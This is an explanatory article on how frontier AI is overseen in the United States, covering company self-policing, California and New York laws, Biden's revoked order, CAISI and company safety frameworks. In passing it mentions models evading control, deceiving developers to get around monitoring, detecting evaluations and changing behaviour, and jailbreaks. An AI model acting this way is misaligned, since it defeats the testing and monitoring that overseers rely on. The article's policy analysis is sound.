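# Self-policing and independent regulation of frontier AI in the United States

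## What frontier AI oversight consists of

Frontier AI oversight means checking the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them, for dangers to the public. In the United States the companies do most of that checking themselves. California and New York have passed laws requiring them to disclose some of it, federal agencies test some models by agreement with their makers, and Congress has not created a regulator for the field. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and outside audits. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Self-policing here means that a company sets, checks and enforces its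 own safety rules, alone or by agreement with others. The main alternative is a statutory regulator, a public body that Congress creates by law and empowers to make and enforce rules.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The list of frontier models changes every few months, but the list of developers changes much more slowly. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in May 2026. Five came from American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The other two came from Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The five American companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord.

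A law needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "the most capable of its day". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The total includes later rounds of training on top of an existing model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. New York aligned its own law, the RAISE Act, with these definitions in March 2026. The law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that a business that only uses a frontier model, or builds a product on top of one, is not a frontier developer.

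*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the practical reason for counting operations rather than testing what a model can do. A developer can measure computing power easily and estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and that model may then fall below the threshold. The threshold may also cover too many models. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025 and that 239 will have done so by 2030. Many of those will presumably be far behind the frontier by then.

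Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. This tracks the danger more closely, but a developer can't determine on its own whether its model is covered and has to ask.

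### The harms at issue

Oversight of frontier models concerns three severe harms. The first is misuse, above all a person using a model's expert help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is cyberattack, whether people direct it or the model acts with little human supervision. The third is loss of control, in which a model evades its developers or users. SB 53 covers "catastrophic" risks of these kinds, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Cyberattack became the most immediate of the three in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own,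 and that its arrival led the White House to consider government review before release. Job losses, deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms are also real concerns, but they mostly arise from how people use AI at all levels of capability, and they fall under other laws.

### Five jobs

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives an early list of three things frontier oversight needs: ways to create safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. These can be divided further into five jobs.

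Someone has to set the standard by deciding which capabilities count as dangerous and what precautions a developer must take when a model reaches them. At present, the developer usually does this itself in a published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, but leaves nearly all of its content to them.

Incident reporting means telling someone outside the company when something goes wrong. The California and New York laws cover incidents such as a theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Companies have 15 days to report an incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's.

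Testing and verification are easily confused. Testing measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, preferably before release. Verification checks whether the company did what it promised and whether its published results are true. Outside experts could test a model exhaustively for a week without learning whether the company kept the same safeguards on afterwards. Lawmakers have not settled who should do the verification. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, which only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

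The last job of oversight is to stop a release or punish a breach. New York will fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

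### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement leaves all five jobs to the company. It knows its model better than anyone and can change its rules quickly, which is useful when the technology moves this fast. But competition can push it to weaken those rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes Anthropic abandoning a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead". Companies could in principle agree to hold back together, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no power to compel anyone.

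In the second arrangement, a company makes a voluntary commitment that it has negotiated with a government. Examples include the Accord and the agreements under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. CAISI is an office of the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. These commitments give the government useful access and information, but it cannot penalize a company that withdraws. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which lets both sides learn about a model, from accountability, which usually requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments.

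In a third arrangement, a private body checks developers and a public body supervises the private one. California's pending SB 813 would set up a commission to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers and can grant the ones they approve some protection in lawsuits. Joining would be optional. Thomas prefers a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with compulsory membership, modeled on FINRA, which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes the rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. Under Thomas's scheme, for example, a developer whose model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger would have to submit results from further tests. If the results were poor, the developer would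 have to add safeguards or not release the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body would suspend the model and fine the company. If the industry body did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

Under the fourth arrangement, a statutory regulator holds the powers directly. No such federal regulator exists for frontier AI. The nearest American example is the office New York is creating inside its Department of Financial Services, which will be able to write rules and seek fines once the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office will oversee disclosure, though, and the powers DWT describes do not include blocking a release. A stronger regulator might have that power, up to full licensing, under which developers would need government approval before releasing any model.

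| Job | Company alone | Promise negotiated with government | Private checker under public supervision | Statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The company, in its safety framework | Company and officials agree on broad aims; the company fills in the rest | A public commission, or an industry body whose rules an agency approves | The regulator, within limits that the statute sets |
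| Reporting incidents | The company decides whether to tell anyone | The company tells whomever it promised to tell | The company tells the checker or the supervising agency, as the scheme's rules provide | The company must tell the regulator by a deadline |
| Testing | The company and any outsiders it invites | The company, plus government testers it agrees to admit | The company, the checker, or both | The company under the regulator's rules; the regulator may run tests of its own |
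| Verifying | Nobody outside, unless the company hires someone | An auditor or agency that the company has agreed to | The checker, while a public body checks the checker | The regulator's examiners, or auditors it approves |
| Stopping or punishing | Only the company can hold a model back | The company; officials can protest in public | The checker can refuse approval; an industry body with compulsory membership can also suspend and fine | The regulator can fine, and can stop a release if the statute allows it |

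In practice, oversight combines self-policing with independent regulation. A frontier AI company in California today writes its own standard, reports incidents as required by statute, and may have invited the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test its models.

### Independent of whom?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants checks to be "independent". The word can mean that the checker does not depend on the companies it examines for income, staff or future contracts. It can also mean that the president cannot direct the checker.

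An oversight body can easily be independent of AI companies without being independent of the president, or the reverse. The NSA director, who decides which models the June order covers, works for no AI company but serves under the president. An accounting firm that audits a developer under the Accord does not answer to the White House, but it has an incentive to keep the developer as a client. New York's new office will be entirely outside the president's control. Large developers must pay its running costs, but through a compulsory levy that they cannot withdraw when they dislike a finding. A federal regulator could be made independent of the companies in the same way. Making it independent of the president is harder, because that depends on how far the Constitution lets Congress shield an official from presidential control.

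### Statutes, orders, guidance and promises

The same sentence, say "developers shall let an outside auditor examine their safeguards", has quite different force depending on where it appears.

A federal statute becomes law when Congress passes it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house override the president's veto. It binds every company it covers, and only another act of Congress can repeal it, although a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a tradeoff in which statutes take a lot of time and effort to enact but have democratic legitimacy and a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. Congress can ease this tradeoff by authorizing an agency to fill in details through binding rules. The agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. According to the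 Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, an agency that reverses itself must address its earlier findings that point the other way and the "serious reliance interests" of those who planned around the old rule. State legislatures also pass statutes, which bind developers that offer models in the state unless federal law overrides, or preempts, them.

An executive order comes from the president alone and mostly directs federal officials. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, it has legal effect only where the president can point to a power in the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated. A president who wants to command a private company therefore usually needs a statute. The June 2026 order sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. It requires nothing of developers, and one clause rules out reading it as authority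 for mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government nonetheless used export control, a power that Congress has delegated by statute, to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Any later president can revoke an executive order with a signature. For example, Bill Clinton reversed a predecessor's order on the workplace notices that federal contractors must post about union dues, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again.

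Agency guidance is weaker still. In the strict legal sense, it is an agency's statement of how it interprets a law or plans to use its discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) notes that such guidance is generally not binding and does not require public comment, so agencies can issue and revoke it quickly. Most federal guidance on AI is guidance in a looser sense. It consists of technical standards and advice, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, with no underlying rule for a company to break. Courts and regulators still often look to voluntary standards when judging whether a company behaved reasonably, as BBB National Programs observes. Withdrawing a standard therefore removes a benchmark for those judgments, even though it repeals no law.

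Another form of oversight is a promise, which a company makes only for itself and can take back. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of its force. Existing statutes can give a promise some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI law. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers in California to comply with their own published frameworks and barring them from making materially false statements about doing so. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

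## Federal guidance before 2025 and what was withdrawn

Under Joe Biden, the federal government oversaw frontier AI mostly through an executive order, technical guidance and agreements with companies. Congress passed no law on frontier developers. One part of the system was binding on companies because Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Much of the argument over what Trump withdrew in 2025 is about how useful that part was.

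### The 2023 order and its binding duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Most of its 36 pages were instructions to federal agencies on subjects from hiring to health care. Section 4 dealt with "dual-use foundation models", a term close in meaning to frontier models. The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving the people meant to control them. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

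The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of such models. A developer had to describe its current and planned training runs, explain who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical speed reached 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days.

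Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to report safety tests but did not require them to run any, so the headline of Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) was accurate but suggested a broader duty. NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to disclose any tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events, which left a developer that had never tested for these dangers with little to disclose.

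Biden's authority to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets a president steer industry for national defense. The act allows the government to require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office best known for export controls, used this power to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

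That survey happened once. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have made the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it planned to start a training run above the threshold, or to acquire a large cluster, in the next six months. BIS would then send questions about security, model weights and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

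Because the power came from a defense statute, BIS had to justify the rule as a defense measure. It argued that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them. Critics thought this stretched a law about industrial mobilization too far, but no court settled the question.

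The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that responding would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. The agency was estimating the burden of its own rule, so the figure may be low, but even several times as much work would be trivial for companies of this size. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the rule as a way to "keep pace with new developments in AI technology".

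The proposal would have given the government only information. It set no safety standard and gave BIS no say over whether a company released a model. The companies would have run the tests, and although the statute allows inspections, BIS proposed only to send questions.

Two other parts of Order 14110 pointed toward binding rules. One directed the Commerce Department to propose a regulation requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model on their machines. The other directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary guidance into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. White House officials were then to help agencies make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The infrastructure mandates would have applied to businesses that use AI, not to frontier developers as such.

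### NIST's guidance and the AI Safety Institute

NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It doesn't regulate AI companies. It released its main AI guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, on January 26, 2023, nine months before Biden's order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had required NIST to write the framework.

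NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A frontier developer that followed it would decide who is responsible for risk (govern), identify how its model could cause harm, such as by helping someone make a pathogen (map), test how much the model helps (measure), and add safeguards or hold the model back (manage). But the framework doesn't set a limit on how much help is acceptable, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

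Biden's order required NIST to write a companion profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST released the profile on July 26, 2024. It describes risks particular to these models, such as easier access to information about weapons, and suggests actions for each. Like the framework it accompanies, the profile is voluntary.

NIST AI 800-1, a document on managing the misuse of foundation models, was the closest thing to a federal standard for frontier developers. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a revised one in January 2025. It advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model before building it, protect the weights against theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only once they had that risk under control. A company's own safety framework is supposed to do roughly the same things. The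 document was still a draft when Trump took office.

The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023, soon after Biden's order and without a statute establishing it. It could test a company's model only if the company agreed. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company and published the results. This testing was stronger than the reporting duty in one respect, because the government's own experts examined the models instead of relying on the companies' reports. However, the agreements covered only two companies, either of which could have withdrawn.

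### January 2025: one line in a list

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from climate policy to Covid. The text includes no reason specific to AI.

The revocation ended the instructions in Biden's order, including the one to collect reports, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under them. In Order 14148, Trump told two White House officials to review the actions taken under all 78 items and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". He also ordered a review of every national security memorandum from Biden's term. One of these was the White House's October 2024 memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial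 Intelligence*, which had made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made it federal policy to sustain American "global AI dominance" and ordered a second review, limited to AI actions. Presidential advisers had to identify anything done under Biden's order that might hinder this policy, and the responsible agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

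Even official accounts confuse Orders 14148 and 14179. An entry in an OECD (2026) policy database dates Order 14179 to January 20, three days early, and says it revoked Biden's order and "all actions taken under it". The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, also says Order 14179 revoked Biden's order. But in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), Trump reported to Congress on March 17, 2025 that Order 14148 had revoked it. The claim about "all actions" matters more than the wrong date because it implies that NIST's generative AI profile was withdrawn along with the order that commissioned it, when NIST still offers the profile on its website.

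The BIS reporting rule was easy to drop because BIS never finalized it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. If BIS had finalized it, the new administration would have had to repeal a binding rule, which is a slower process.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute continued to operate after the order was revoked, but its position was uncertain for months. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. News outlets reported the same month that the administration planned to dismiss hundreds of recent hires across NIST.

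On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This was an odd description of the institute's standards, which were voluntary and mostly still drafts, and so had limited only companies that chose to follow them.

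The new mandate kept more of the old one than Lutnick's language suggests. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, help develop guidelines, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, which was nearly the role that Biden's memorandum had given the institute. The new tasks were to evaluate foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden behavior, and to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

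The list of dangers also changed, with CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had named these too, along with models that evade human control, and under it the government asked companies about self-replication. The words "such as" mean CAISI could still work on loss of control, but it was no longer a named concern.

Observers disagreed about how much the change meant. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift toward AI's commercial potential, with some safety evaluation continuing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from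 long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competition.

Later evidence partly supports both views. CAISI kept testing models before release and signed up more companies, as MacKenzie would have expected. But slides from NIST (2026) list its focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for danger fits under "secure deployment" but is not listed separately. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White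 House* (2026).

### The July 2025 action plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House released the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Order 14179 had called for. It recommended that NIST revise its risk framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) noted that the plan also directed the White House budget office to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and that the office had already replaced the two memoranda on federal use and purchasing. While trying to cut regulation, the administration also sought to keep the national security testing, and the plan called on the government to evaluate new security risks from AI, such as sophisticated cyberattacks.

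The edits to the framework matter less for frontier oversight than the attention they received suggests. They leave its four functions unchanged, and the three topics have little to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. The edits matter more to businesses that use AI. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that companies relying on the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted to guard against risks such as misinformation. The revision has also been slow: in 2026 NIST was still offering the 2023 text, with a notice that a new version was in progress. In April it published a concept note for a further profile, on critical infrastructure.

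### What was left

The table follows each piece of the earlier system through 2025.

| Item | Whom it bound | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies | **Revoked** on January 20 |
| Duty to report training runs and test results | Developers and owners of large clusters | **Lapsed** with the order; the Defense Production Act itself did not change |
| BIS rule for quarterly reports | Nobody yet; it was a proposal | **Lapsed** unfinished |
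| Plan for cloud providers to report foreign training runs | Nobody yet; it also needed a regulation | **Revoked** as an instruction to Commerce |
| Budget office memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI | Federal agencies | **Rewritten** as M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | **Left standing**, with a rewrite ordered in July |
| NIST generative AI profile | Nobody | **Left standing** |
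| Draft NIST guidance on misuse | Nobody | **Left standing** as a draft |
| AI Safety Institute | It had no power to bind anyone | **Rewritten**: new name and mandate in June |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies, for as long as they chose to take part | **Left standing** |
| Companies' own safety promises of 2023 | The companies, morally | **Left standing** |

As the last row shows, Trump's order did not end the safety promises that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023, although people often assume it did. The first seven companies made theirs in July of that year, three months before Biden signed his order, so the promises can't have been actions taken under it. They are not among the 78 items that Trump revoked, and Order 14179 doesn't mention them. A president also couldn't revoke them, because they belong to the companies. However, the officials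 who had negotiated the promises left the White House in January 2025, and their successors had no stake in asking about them.

### How much protection was lost

Politicians in both parties have described the rollback as a major change. In his December 2025 order, Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". When Trump set up voluntary government review of frontier models in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told CIO Dive that the review could not undo "the years wasted on dismantling" vital parts of the country's cyber defenses.

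The documents give little support to the claim of paralysis. The only duty on developers was to file reports, which would have taken about as much work as a few full-time jobs across the whole industry. It covered at most 15 companies and did not require any of them to change a model or delay a release. The order did plan for mandates on critical infrastructure, so opponents could reasonably worry that the reports were a first step, but nobody had yet written those rules.

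In January 2025 the federal government had one completed survey, a proposed rule, some voluntary advice, and testing agreements with two companies. The advice and the agreements stayed in place. These facts count against the claim that Trump dismantled a working system of protection.

The loss of the reporting duty still mattered, mostly because it lapsed just before it would have started covering the models it was meant for. BIS had set the threshold above nearly every model in use in 2024, but the first models had passed it by the middle of 2025. From then on, developers would have had to notify the government before a large training run and share any dangerous results afterwards, whether or not they liked the current administration.

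The reporting duty would have added more for some companies than for others. Anthropic already let the government test its models, so a quarterly questionnaire about a model like Mythos would probably have told officials little that they couldn't learn for themselves. Google, Meta and xAI had no testing agreement in January 2025, so the duty was the only formal way the government was sure to see their safety results. Google DeepMind and xAI later agreed to testing, which narrowed the gap. Developers can still decline testing, and officials would presumably most want to hear from those that do.

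### The argument over a statute

In October 2024, before Trump returned to office, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law by the end of the year, but Congress did not. In June 2025, Lutnick issued a press release giving the institute a new name, new priorities and a narrower list of dangers, with no vote or public comment period. For supporters of a statute, this confirmed their fear that a new administration could dismantle or redirect whatever its predecessor had created by order.

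The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation". The Trump administration and its allies objected to federal rules as such and thought a statute would only make them harder to remove. They could also point out that testing continued without a law requiring it, because the companies and the new administration both found it useful. The need for compulsion looks weaker if cooperation can survive under a government so hostile to the policy under which it began.

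That argument works for testing willing companies, but not for the reporting duty, which was meant for unwilling ones and did not survive. Its end also complicates the case for a statute, because the duty was based on one. The Defense Production Act allowed the president to demand reports but did not require it, so a new president could stop asking for them. By contrast, Congress had instructed NIST to write its framework, which outlasted the revocation, although the White House could still order changes to its contents. So a law that only gives the executive branch new powers over frontier developers could also go unused, and a law that creates a regulator without saying what it must check would let a later administration change what it checks.

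Trump's June 2026 order again relies on companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

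## Safety rules that companies write for themselves

A frontier developer that has no testing agreement with the government follows mostly its own rules before releasing a model. These rules began in 2023 as a few pages of promises to the White House. The largest developers have since written safety frameworks, with procedures for testing a model and deciding whether to release it. No American law required a framework until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

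### The White House promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI, announced only days before the first round, did not sign.

Two of the commitments were about product safety. Companies would have staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as helping users with weapons or hacking, and would share what they learned with governments and each other. Two more were about security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study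 harms to society such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, which then meant models beyond GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Most of the new signatories were well behind the frontier, so under the July wording they would have promised almost nothing.

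The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They and the White House evidently meant the commitments to be temporary, but they have now lasted more than three years. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies were keeping them.

### What outsiders could confirm

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of the pairs and settled the rest with their colleagues.

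The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%. This score is inflated because half of the signatories made no such models and passed automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic documented a program to detect insider threats. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would have wanted to advertise those anyway.

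These scores measure what an outsider could confirm, which may be quite different from what the companies did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. A zero for weight security could mean that a company left its weights exposed, or that it protected them well and didn't want to help thieves by explaining how. Some signatories barely developed models and had few weights to protect. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got its point for child protection because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

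The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed any company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the September group averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fit the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish a report on what they did, perhaps after six months.

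Two recurring scorecards cover more than the White House list. University researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't only reflect growing secrecy. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

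The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute is not neutral, but its ranking broadly agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, which also placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta. Differences between companies matter in any system of promises because the public is exposed to even the least careful developer.

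### From Seoul to the safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories this time included xAI and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model.

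None of the White House commitments had required a company to stop developing or releasing a model. The Seoul promise was weak because each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable. Some companies were also slow to publish their safety rules. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August.

The idea of a safety framework predates the summit. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the original aim as a "forcing function". If a company has said publicly that training a model with a certain ability would be unsafe without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to get those protections ready in time. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google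 DeepMind followed within months.

### How a framework works

A framework begins with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four such thresholds. The lowest covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use existing chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could help people invent new weapons of this kind. The other two cover models that could sabotage the organizations relying on them and models that could automate research, including AI research.

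The company then evaluates each new model to see whether it has reached a threshold. This has turned out to be harder than companies assumed in their early frameworks. Anthropic (2026) explained in the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can also distort the results, because they can detect an evaluation and change their behavior.

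If a model has reached a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to keep its models from helping people make existing biological weapons. These are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays people to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and protects the model's weights against theft.

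Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. The trust chooses part of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

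| Step | Who decides at Anthropic | What the policy lets outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it; the board approves it after consulting the trust | Read it |
| Evaluating models | Company experts run tests and draft a risk report every three to six months | Review the report if Anthropic invites them, the trust asks for it, or the policy requires it |
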